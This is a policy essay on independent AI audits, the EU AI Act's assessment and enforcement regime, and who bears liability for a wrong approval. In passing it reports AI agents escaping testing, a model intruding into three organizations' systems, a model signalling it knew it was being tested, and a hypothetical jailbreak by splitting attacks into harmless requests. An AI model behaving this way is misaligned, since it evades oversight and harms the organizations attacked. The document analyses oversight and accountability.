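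For its August report on GPT-5, METR could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR disclosed this and stated that none of the other reports on its website had required such approval. The report therefore failed the test on publication, though it passed the one on payment. Access to confidential information can conflict with freedom to publish, because a developer that shares more secrets has a better reason to demand control over what the evaluator writes.

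In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or scheme, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published this advice in its system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. The disclosure was candid, but readers learned of the outside warning from the company it was about.

Apollo had much less time with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo received a first version on 24 January 2026, and the model went on sale on 5 February. The model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo decided it couldn't learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further work, and gave no formal assessment. Apollo was free to decline, but the release didn't depend on Apollo giving an assessment.

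Public bodies avoid the payment problem but can fail the other tests. CAISI, for example, sees only what developers agree to show it. Publication may also depend on the government, so an evaluator that is independent of the developer may still be unable to tell the public what it found. The lawsuit over the undisclosed US testing scheme, reported by Hale, illustrates this.

The EU's code of practice calls on developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). This lowers the cost of testing, but the evaluator still has to pay its staff. Free access to a public chatbot also shows less than access to the model's reasoning or training records.

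Readers often can't apply the four tests to an evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. It proposes a standard card that would state these, along with the scope of the evaluation, the resources the auditor could use and who reviewed the result. Such a card costs almost nothing, and a regulator could require one before any pooled fund or clearinghouse exists. But the card would reveal conflicts of interest without removing them.

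### Four remedies

A pooled fund breaks the direct link between one developer's payment and one auditor's income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund run by an independent nonprofit. The nonprofit would set minimum requirements for assessors, including good internal security and a record of testing models for weaknesses. Industry, academics and nonprofits would help write the requirements. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund could pay for 25 assessments at $2 million each. If one developer left in protest at a critical report, the fund could pay for five fewer. Compulsory fees would prevent this, but would require a law. The fund also wouldn't guarantee access, so a developer could pay its share and still refuse to let an assessor see a new model.

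Assignment by a regulator prevents developers from shopping for a lenient auditor and, if the regulator also controls renewals, from dismissing a strict one. The main drawback is the time a new auditor needs to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where this takes long, as in financial auditing. But a longer assignment gives the auditor more time to grow close to the company. The regulator may also have few firms to choose from. If only six firms can audit a frontier developer, and three have recently advised it and two have no staff available, the random draw has only one candidate. Officials could also abuse the power by sending a hostile auditor to a company the government dislikes.

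Repeat checks catch auditors that skip work or misreport results. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the full cost of their reforms, including the cost of cleaner production, at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. No comparable estimate exists for AI. A second team rechecking an AI audit would need computing power, skilled staff and access to the same secrets, and that access would create another opportunity for theft. The recheck would be much more useful for testing claims with a clear answer, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it reported, than for testing a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

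The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to set minimum standards for auditors, accredit those that meet them and assign them to audits. Developers that opt in would pay fees to support the system, including new audit firms. This would go further than the reforms after Enron, which still let listed companies choose their own auditors.

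The proposal's weak point is its optional fee. The accounting oversight board spends several hundred million dollars a year and can charge every listed company a share. A clearinghouse that relies on voluntary fees could not budget as confidently, and the riskiest developers might never join. Connecticut's voluntary pilot for IVOs has a similar limit, since a company that expects to fail can stay out. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the state sets safety outcomes, independent experts check products against them, and participating companies earn a trusted signal for the market.

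A clearinghouse could also come under political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and proposes accredited private auditors as part of the solution. But the government would directly oversee its proposed clearinghouse, so a president could try to influence which auditors are accredited or which companies they examine. Assigning auditors at random from a published list of qualified firms would make this harder, because outsiders could check the draw.

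The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. An optional clearinghouse that assigns auditors would risk this if a developer could leave after a bad report, hire a more lenient auditor and advertise the second result. A law that already requires an audit, such as the one in Illinois, could prevent this by accepting only reports from auditors the clearinghouse assigned.

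## How the EU AI Act divides the gate among all three

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a company, a private assessor or a public authority can stop a deployment depends on the system. Companies that make high-risk systems mostly approve their own. For some products, such as many medical devices that contain AI, an outside assessor has to approve the product before the first sale. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can release them without anyone's approval, though the European Commission can later restrict or recall a model.

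Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. A notified body is an assessor, usually a private firm, that a member state has designated to check products against EU law. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The EU published this amending law nine days before that date.

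| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then) |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
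| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The Digital Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their single contact point.

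The postponement also widens an exemption. A high-risk system that is on the market before the rules apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, and selling a single unit exempts later units of the same model. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 may therefore never have to assess it, as long as the company doesn't significantly change the design or intend the tool for public authorities.

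### Providers classify their own systems

Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law requires a third party to assess. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

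The provider makes this classification. It depends on the intended purpose the provider specifies for the system, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) notes that sales material counts as well as the instructions. A vendor that advertises software for shortlisting applicants therefore can't easily avoid the high-risk classification by calling it an office tool in the manual.

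Even a system with a listed use can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm. Under the text of *Article 6* published by the European Commission, it must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate things like their performance or reliability, is always high-risk.

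A provider that relies on one of these conditions must record its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration. Lawmakers kept it but dropped the short summary of the provider's reasons, so outsiders can see which condition a provider relied on but not why it thought the condition applied. A national authority can still ask for the full assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

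New York's hiring law has the same weakness, but in the EU an authority can start from a list of the providers that opted out. That list won't include a provider that never considered the question or decided that its product wasn't AI. Providers have also had little official help with borderline cases. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft open for comments that July.

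### Who assesses a high-risk system

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, someone must check that it meets the Act's requirements, including those for data quality, accuracy, security and human oversight. *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, together with the changes in the Digital Omnibus, sets out who does this check.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider |
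| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied official technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Biometric systems that need a notified body and are meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions | A public authority acting as the notified body |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body |

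The public authority is usually the national data protection authority, or the European Data Protection Supervisor if the system is for an EU institution. The same authority supervises the system once it is in use, so it may later have to admit that its assessment was wrong.

A provider that assesses itself follows Annex VI. It verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that it designed and developed the system as documented, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. It then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the system and, for most Annex III uses, registers it, all without an outsider having to read the documentation first.

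Annex VII, the route for biometric systems that go to a notified body, works much more like an approval law. The notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation. It can see the training and test data, demand more tests and run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. If the notified body refuses a certificate, the provider may not sell the system. A certificate lasts at most four years for a biometric system, or five for AI in a regulated product, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw it earlier.

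Here an independent auditor, the notified body, holds the decision power. But the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, as plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. The Act bars notified bodies from consulting for the companies they assess. It also requires a body that refuses a certificate to tell the others, which makes it harder for providers to shop for a lenient body.

The Digital Omnibus changes who chooses the assessor in a small group of cases. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and entrusts it to a notified body. The company still pays that body directly but can't choose it. The Commission can also take the work away from a notified body that does it badly. Extending this arrangement to all notified bodies would remove one of the main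 conflicts of interest without a new source of public money.

For regulated products, the Omnibus mostly limits outside assessment. If the law for a product lets manufacturers rely on official standards instead of a third-party procedure, they can still do so when the product contains high-risk AI. The Omnibus also moves machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

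### What the deploying organization must do

Some deploying organizations must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system from Annex III. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any organization that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt. In the assessment, the organization describes how and how often it will use the system, who might be harmed and how, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if harm occurs.

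The organization then sends the result to the national market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products already on sale. This is a notification, so the organization doesn't have to wait for a reply. The Act gives nobody the power to refuse use simply because the assessment looks bad, though the authority can use its ordinary powers if the system presents a risk. In this respect the procedure is weaker than prior consultation under the GDPR.

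Other duties work as gates. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that should be in the EU database but isn't. Any deploying organization that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used according to its instructions, must suspend use and tell the provider and the authority.

Police who run facial recognition on recorded footage to find a particular suspect face a more demanding gate. They need authorization from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding, beforehand or within 48 hours. If authorization is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to that use. They don't need authorization for the first identification of a potential suspect on the basis of objective facts. This gate covers a single investigation, while most of the Act's checks cover a product for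 years. The Act forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places except for a few listed purposes. Even then they need authorization beforehand, though in an urgent case they can start first and request it within 24 hours.

### A hiring tool, step by step

Suppose a Portuguese vendor first sells a tool in 2028 that ranks job applicants by predicted performance. Employment is an Annex III use, and the Annex III rules will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The vendor can't claim that the ranking is only preparatory, because the tool profiles people. If the tool only converted CVs into a standard layout, the vendor could probably register it as a narrow procedural task and skip the other requirements.

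The vendor tests the tool, finds that it meets the requirements and signs the declaration. A German retailer then buys it. The retailer must follow the vendor's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the tool, and tell applicants, affected workers and workers' representatives about its use. It doesn't have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment, though a city government that bought the same tool would.

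| Step | Who triggers it | Who tests | Who decides | Who can reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The vendor, by defining the purpose | The vendor | The vendor | The national authority |
| Conformity assessment | The vendor, before the first sale | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor, after a substantial modification; the national authority |
| Use by the retailer | The retailer | The retailer monitors the tool in use | The retailer | The retailer, which must suspend use if it sees a risk; the national authority |
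| Use by the city | The city | The city, through its impact assessment | The city | The city; the national authority |

When the vendor retrains the tool, a new assessment is needed only if the modification is substantial. Changes that the vendor planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial, much as under the FDA's change control plans. If the retailer substantially modifies the tool, or sells it under its own name, the retailer becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. If a developer such as OpenAI had built the tool on its own model, the AI Office would normally replace the national authority.

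New York's law would require the employer to get an independent bias audit of the hiring tool. The EU imposes far more requirements on the tool and can order its withdrawal, but it lets the company that sells the tool certify compliance, so no outsider has to examine it before an employer uses it to screen applicants.

### The case for self-assessment

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it argued that internal checks followed by strong enforcement were reasonable at an early stage, because AI was very innovative and "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". The final Act repeats the point in its preamble, limiting third-party assessment outside regulated products "at least in an initial phase". The Act lets the Commission extend notified-body assessment to the other Annex III uses, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified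 bodies.

The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion that year, arguing that high-risk AI should generally undergo third-party assessment before deployment. Their case is strongest for tools used on people who didn't choose them. A hospital that buys a bad diagnostic system has the expertise to notice and a reason to complain, but a rejected applicant usually doesn't know how the tool ranked anyone else.

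The Commission's worry about capacity was justified. The EU tightened its medical device rules in 2021, and by October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications to notified bodies, which had issued fewer than 2,000 certificates. The EU then postponed the deadlines to keep devices from disappearing from hospitals. If 2,000 vendors needed certificates for hiring and credit tools, and 20 notified bodies could each handle 25 a year, the last vendor would wait four years. (These last figures are invented.)

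The Digital Omnibus is meant to increase the supply of notified bodies. Those that already assess products such as medical devices can assess the AI in them if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A firm seeking designation under both laws can submit one application where the product law allows it. These changes do little for hiring or credit tools, because their vendors don't have to hire a notified body and assessment firms therefore have little reason to build the expertise. If the Commission waits for enough capacity before requiring outside assessment, it may wait indefinitely. It could instead announce a start date several years ahead and begin with one use, such as hiring.

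Self-assessment would also be easier to defend if enforcement afterwards were strong, but the national authorities that are supposed to provide it were one of the reasons for the delay. Certification by a notified body isn't a guarantee either, as the litigation over defective breast implants showed.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU, if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold. Another 2 × 10^24 operations of training would take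 it over, because the Act counts the total.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the notification can arrive months before the model is finished. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

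The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the Commission appoints. Its criteria include the model's test performance and number of users. This power would cover a model like OpenAI's o1-mini, which was very capable for its training compute. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

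Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before release, and notification starts no waiting period. Articles 90 to 93 instead give the Commission powers that it can use in stages:

- It can demand documents and information.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access to the model, including its source code.
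- It can require a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.
- It can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, where this is necessary and appropriate.

The scientific panel can trigger this process with an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, but the Commission decides whether to act. A developer that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

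These powers resemble those the US government used against Fable 5, but here a statute on AI defines them. The Commission can open a dialogue with the developer before demanding access or a change, and the developer can offer binding commitments. The developer can also challenge a decision in the EU's courts. This staged procedure is fairer than the American letter, but the Act doesn't say how quickly the Commission must move if the danger is immediate.

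### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must comply in some other way. Meta declined to sign that summer, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

The chapter on safety calls for a developer to set out in a written framework, in advance, what level of risk it will accept. For each model, the developer examines at least four dangers, which are harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It tests the model, estimates the remaining risk and goes ahead only if it finds that risk acceptable. By the time the model goes on the market, the developer must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining this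 decision. In some circumstances, it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one.

The developer must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. This mostly helps developers releasing smaller or slightly changed versions. The second applies if the developer looked early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluators. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

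Both exceptions are reasonable, since without them a shortage of evaluators could block every release. But the developer makes the initial decision about whether a model is similar enough and whether a candidate is qualified. A call for evaluators that offered two weeks of limited access for little money might well attract nobody. The developer has to justify the absence of outside evaluators in the Model Report, so the AI Office could object, though perhaps only after release. Under the Code, even a highly critical evaluator can't veto a release, and its report is one of the things the developer considers.

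### A frontier model, step by step

Suppose a Californian developer approves a plan on 2 March to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It must notify the Commission by 16 March. Training ends in August, and the developer and two outside evaluators test the model in September. One evaluator warns that the model could help an amateur attack a hospital network. The developer adds safeguards and judges the remaining risk acceptable. On 1 October it releases the model in the EU and sends its Model Report.

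| Step | Who triggers it | Who tests | Who decides | Who can reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk status | The developer, by notifying; for models below the threshold, the Commission, sometimes after an alert | The developer estimates its compute; the Commission assesses capabilities and reach | The law presumes the status; the Commission decides on objections and designations | The Commission, including at the developer's request |
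| Release | The developer | The developer and outside evaluators | The developer | The developer; the Commission |
| Restriction or recall | The Commission, sometimes after an alert | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The Commission | The Commission; the EU's courts |

The Commission would have known about the model for more than six months by the release date, much longer than the 30 days of access in the American voluntary scheme. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But if it hasn't asked for anything by 1 October, its staff may first read the evaluator's warning after the public has started using the model.

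### The Commission's first months with its powers

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. More than 30 providers received them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so people outside the Commission can report concerns.

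The summer's break-ins were a harder test of the Act. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests for information about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organizations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

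*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the question as whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI said that the more capable model in its incident was never meant for release. But the Act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and a developer must notify the Commission about such a model before it is finished. The Commission has an easier case when the model is already on sale, or when the developer also uses the safeguards in question for its public products.

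The broad reading fits the Act's purpose better, because a model that can break into other companies' computers is dangerous before anyone sells it. But a preamble can't override an exemption in the Act itself, so the Commission might lose in court. An amendment explicitly covering dangerous tests would be safer than relying on an argument about what counts as development.

So far the Commission is known to have used only the mildest of its powers over models. Starting with those is sensible, but it also reflects how few staff the Commission has. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. That is little more than one for each provider that received a request in August. If the unit had to approve every systemic-risk model before release, it would probably delay many of them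 or approve them without much scrutiny. Its present powers let it choose the few models that worry it most, and the early notifications give it time to do so before they are released.

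## Who answers for a wrong decision under each arrangement

A regulator with a small staff will sometimes approve a dangerous model, and so will a careful developer or auditor. The arrangement determines what then happens to the people who approved it, as a hypothetical case shows.

Before a release, testers find that a new model refuses to help with most cyberattacks but sometimes helps if a user splits an attack into small requests that look harmless. Whoever controls the gate reads this result, judges the risk acceptable and clears the model. Two months later, criminals use the model to shut down the computers of 30 hospitals. Several patients die, and the hospitals lose $2 billion.

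### If the developer cleared its own model

The chief executive made the decision and has to explain it to the board, which can replace the chief executive. Outsiders depend on what the company wrote down at the time. In California the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer broke its published safety framework. But a developer that followed a lax framework can't be penalized on that ground, and any penalty doesn't go to the families.

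The families can sue, but they have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the deaths. The developer will reply that criminals caused the deaths, and US courts often accept this unless the crime was foreseeable. The test result helps the families because it shows that the developer knew about this kind of misuse. A lawsuit can also force the developer to hand over internal documents.

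Many outsiders may demand an explanation after a wrong decision, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Yet the public record comes largely from OpenAI. The other main sources are Hugging Face's account and a report by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. That report did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

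Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue", because the word suggests that nobody could have controlled them. They want investigators to start with the managers' decisions. For instance, OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its models were involved but did not shut down the research models until 23 July, and it found one version still running on 29 July.

An inquiry into a wrong decision should begin with the company, because a court can order a company, but not a model, to pay. Investigators also need to understand the model's behaviour, because negligence depends partly on what the company could have foreseen. A company has some excuse when a model first does something unexpected, but much less if it happens again.

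### If a regulator approved it

The head of the agency has to explain the approval to the legislature, which can cut the agency's budget or force out its leaders. The agency's file should contain the application, the test results and the reviewers' reasons. The developer also has to explain itself to the agency, which can withdraw the approval. This arrangement provides a better record and a more public forum than a company's own gate, but the families may find it harder to get compensation.

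The Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) is the leading US case on how approval affects a manufacturer's liability. In 1996, a Medtronic catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery while his doctor was trying to widen the artery. The doctor had inflated the catheter beyond the limit on its label, in a type of artery the label warned against. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, which required the agency's most demanding kind of review and took it an average of 1,200 hours per application.

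A 1976 statute forbids states to impose safety requirements on a medical device that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Court held that the Riegels' claims would impose such a requirement, because a jury that found the approved design unsafe would in effect demand a different one. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* reports an eight-to-one vote and lists the claims that approval can block, including negligence in design, testing and labelling, and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault.

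The Court had decided differently in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), where a patient sued over a failed pacemaker that had reached the market through the 510(k) route. The Court reasoned that the FDA reviews such devices for equivalence to an earlier device rather than for safety, so it had set no safety requirement that a jury's verdict could contradict. In 2005 the FDA authorized 3,148 devices through this route and gave premarket approval to only 32. Most AI medical devices have also taken the 510(k) route, so the people they injure can generally still sue.

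Together, the two cases give a manufacturer more protection after a more thorough review. But that protection came from a clause Congress wrote for medical devices. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue the maker of an FDA-approved drug, for which Congress had written no such clause. An AI approval law would therefore have to specify how approval affects the developer's liability, or leave courts to decide after someone has been harmed.

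The best argument for protecting developers is that a jury sees the people a product hurt but not those it helped, while the regulator weighs both. The main argument against doing so is that the regulator relies on the developer's evidence and sees the model for only a few months. A protected developer also has less reason to keep looking for dangers after release. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by withdrawing protection from any developer that hides a test result or is slow to report an incident. Under *Riegel*, states may already let patients sue over a breach of the federal requirements, though the Court declined to decide whether the Riegels had brought such a claim.

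The early draft of California's SB 813 offered developers of certified models a milder protection, a presumption that they had taken reasonable care, which legislators later removed. Under that draft, the hospital patients' families could still have sued, but they would have had to prove that the developer had not taken reasonable care, using records that mostly belonged to the developer.

### When the state pays for a bad approval

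The families might sue the government instead. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence suits against the United States but excludes those about officials' discretionary decisions. *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) illustrates the limits of that exclusion. According to Casebriefs' *Berkovitz v. United States*, a two-month-old boy developed polio a month after taking an oral vaccine and was left completely paralysed and in need of a respirator. The case note *Discretionary Function Exception to Federal Tort Claims Act Does Not Bar Claim* explains that his family argued officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving required test data.

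The Supreme Court asked whether the officials had a choice. If the law prescribed a step and they skipped it, the exclusion doesn't apply. If they had a choice, the exclusion applies only if it was the kind of judgement that Congress meant to protect, such as weighing safety against cost. The family's suit could therefore go ahead, though the Court did not decide whether the government was liable. LSU Law's *Ministerial Tasks* contrasts the case with *Varig Airlines* (1984), which followed a fatal fire aboard a Boeing 707. The government was immune in that case because officials had used their discretion when they decided to check manufacturers' compliance only by sampling.

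An AI approval law might require the regulator to obtain the results of five named tests. If the regulator approved the hospital model with only four, the families might have a case, but they probably wouldn't if it had read all five and wrongly judged the risk acceptable. The state's liability therefore depends partly on how precisely legislators define the regulator's duties. They could reasonably specify the evidence in detail and leave officials free to judge it, so that the government would be liable for skipping a test but not for every honest misjudgement.

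German law is stricter with claimants in at least one field. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) describes how German law shields the financial regulator BaFin, which had banned investors from betting against shares in Wirecard, a payments company that later collapsed in an accounting scandal. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this protection, reasoning that the EU rules on such bets exist to keep markets stable and give individuals no right to sue. An AI law that stated whom it protects would at least leave less room for this argument.

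If *Riegel*-style protection covers the developer and the discretionary exclusion covers the state, the families may have nobody to sue. The arrangement with the most thorough check of the four could therefore leave injured people with the fewest remedies. One possible solution is a compensation programme like the one in US vaccine law, which is funded by a tax on each dose, pays people for certain injuries and limits suits against manufacturers. A similar fund for approved AI models would need much more money, since one accident could injure thousands of people.

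### If an auditor certified it

The auditor has to explain itself to its client and to its licensing body, which can withdraw its licence. Its working papers are usually confidential, so the families may need a court order to see them. It is less clear whether the auditor owes the families anything, because they never had a contract with it.

The PIP breast implant cases are the closest precedent, because a notified body had certified the manufacturer. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, had filled implants with industrial silicone. After the fraud came to light in 2010, Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed. PIP became insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had assessed PIP's quality system (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017). TÜV Rheinland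 had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice.

Irish Legal News reports in *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* that the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But the body had to act if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. Palmer and Campbell (2017) point out in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the Court recognized that the notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from the body.

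German and French courts reached different results. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. France's highest court overturned a decision that had favoured TÜV Rheinland in October 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the firm negligent, 11 years after the fraud came to light. Patients' chances of compensation therefore depended on where they sued, even though they had the same implants, assessed by the same firm.

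An AI auditor in the hospital case would have a weak defense under the 2017 ruling, because it had read the worrying test result and certified the model anyway. An auditor that never asked for the result might be safer, so a liability rule based only on what auditors knew would reward them for not looking. Lawmakers can avoid this by prescribing what an auditor must examine, as the EU did when it later required unannounced inspections of medical device manufacturers.

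The precedent may soon matter for AI. Langenbucher considers TÜV a highly likely candidate to become a notified body under the EU AI Act. The Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. Insurance makes a successful claim worth more, but under the Act, a hospital patient's family must still find a ground for the claim in national law.

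Certification doesn't shield the developer from these claims in the EU. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. A court must presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the injured person shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it. Langenbucher expects providers to hire outside checkers partly because good documentation can help them rebut such a presumption.

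### The argument for gatekeepers

The case for making auditors liable comes from gatekeeper theory, which the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out in 1986. A gatekeeper is an outsider whose cooperation a wrongdoer needs, such as an accountant who must sign a company's accounts. The gatekeeper usually gains less from the wrongdoing than the client does. If penalizing the wrongdoer doesn't work well enough, the law can penalize the gatekeeper for cooperating. For this to work, the gatekeeper must be able to detect the misconduct and prevent it by withholding cooperation, and the expected penalty for cooperating must exceed what the client pays.

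AI auditors only partly meet the condition on detection. They can find out whether a developer ran a promised test, but it is much harder to establish whether a model's safeguards will hold against millions of users. Even financial auditors face what Langenbucher calls an expectations gap, because the public expects them to find errors that they have neither the mandate nor the investigative powers to find. Financial auditors at least have established accounting rules to apply, while the standards for AI are still changing.

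An auditor has real power to withhold cooperation only where the law requires its certificate. Langenbucher finds that such requirements are rare. Exceptions include New York City's bias audits and some biometric systems in the EU. She expects investors, business customers and insurers to demand outside checks even where the law doesn't. This pressure could give auditors some leverage, but she thinks it may be weaker where consumers are concerned, since a company may find it cheaper to sell a poor product and pay for the occasional lawsuit.

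Auditors are supposed to lose more from a damaged reputation than they gain in fees by pleasing a client. An accounting firm with 200 clients paying equal fees loses only 0.5% of its income if it offends one and that client leaves, and it has the trust of the other 199 to protect. But an AI auditor with four frontier developers paying equal fees would lose a quarter of its income. Newer firms also have less reputation to lose. In Gujarat, assigning pollution auditors to clients at random and paying them for accuracy changed these incentives.

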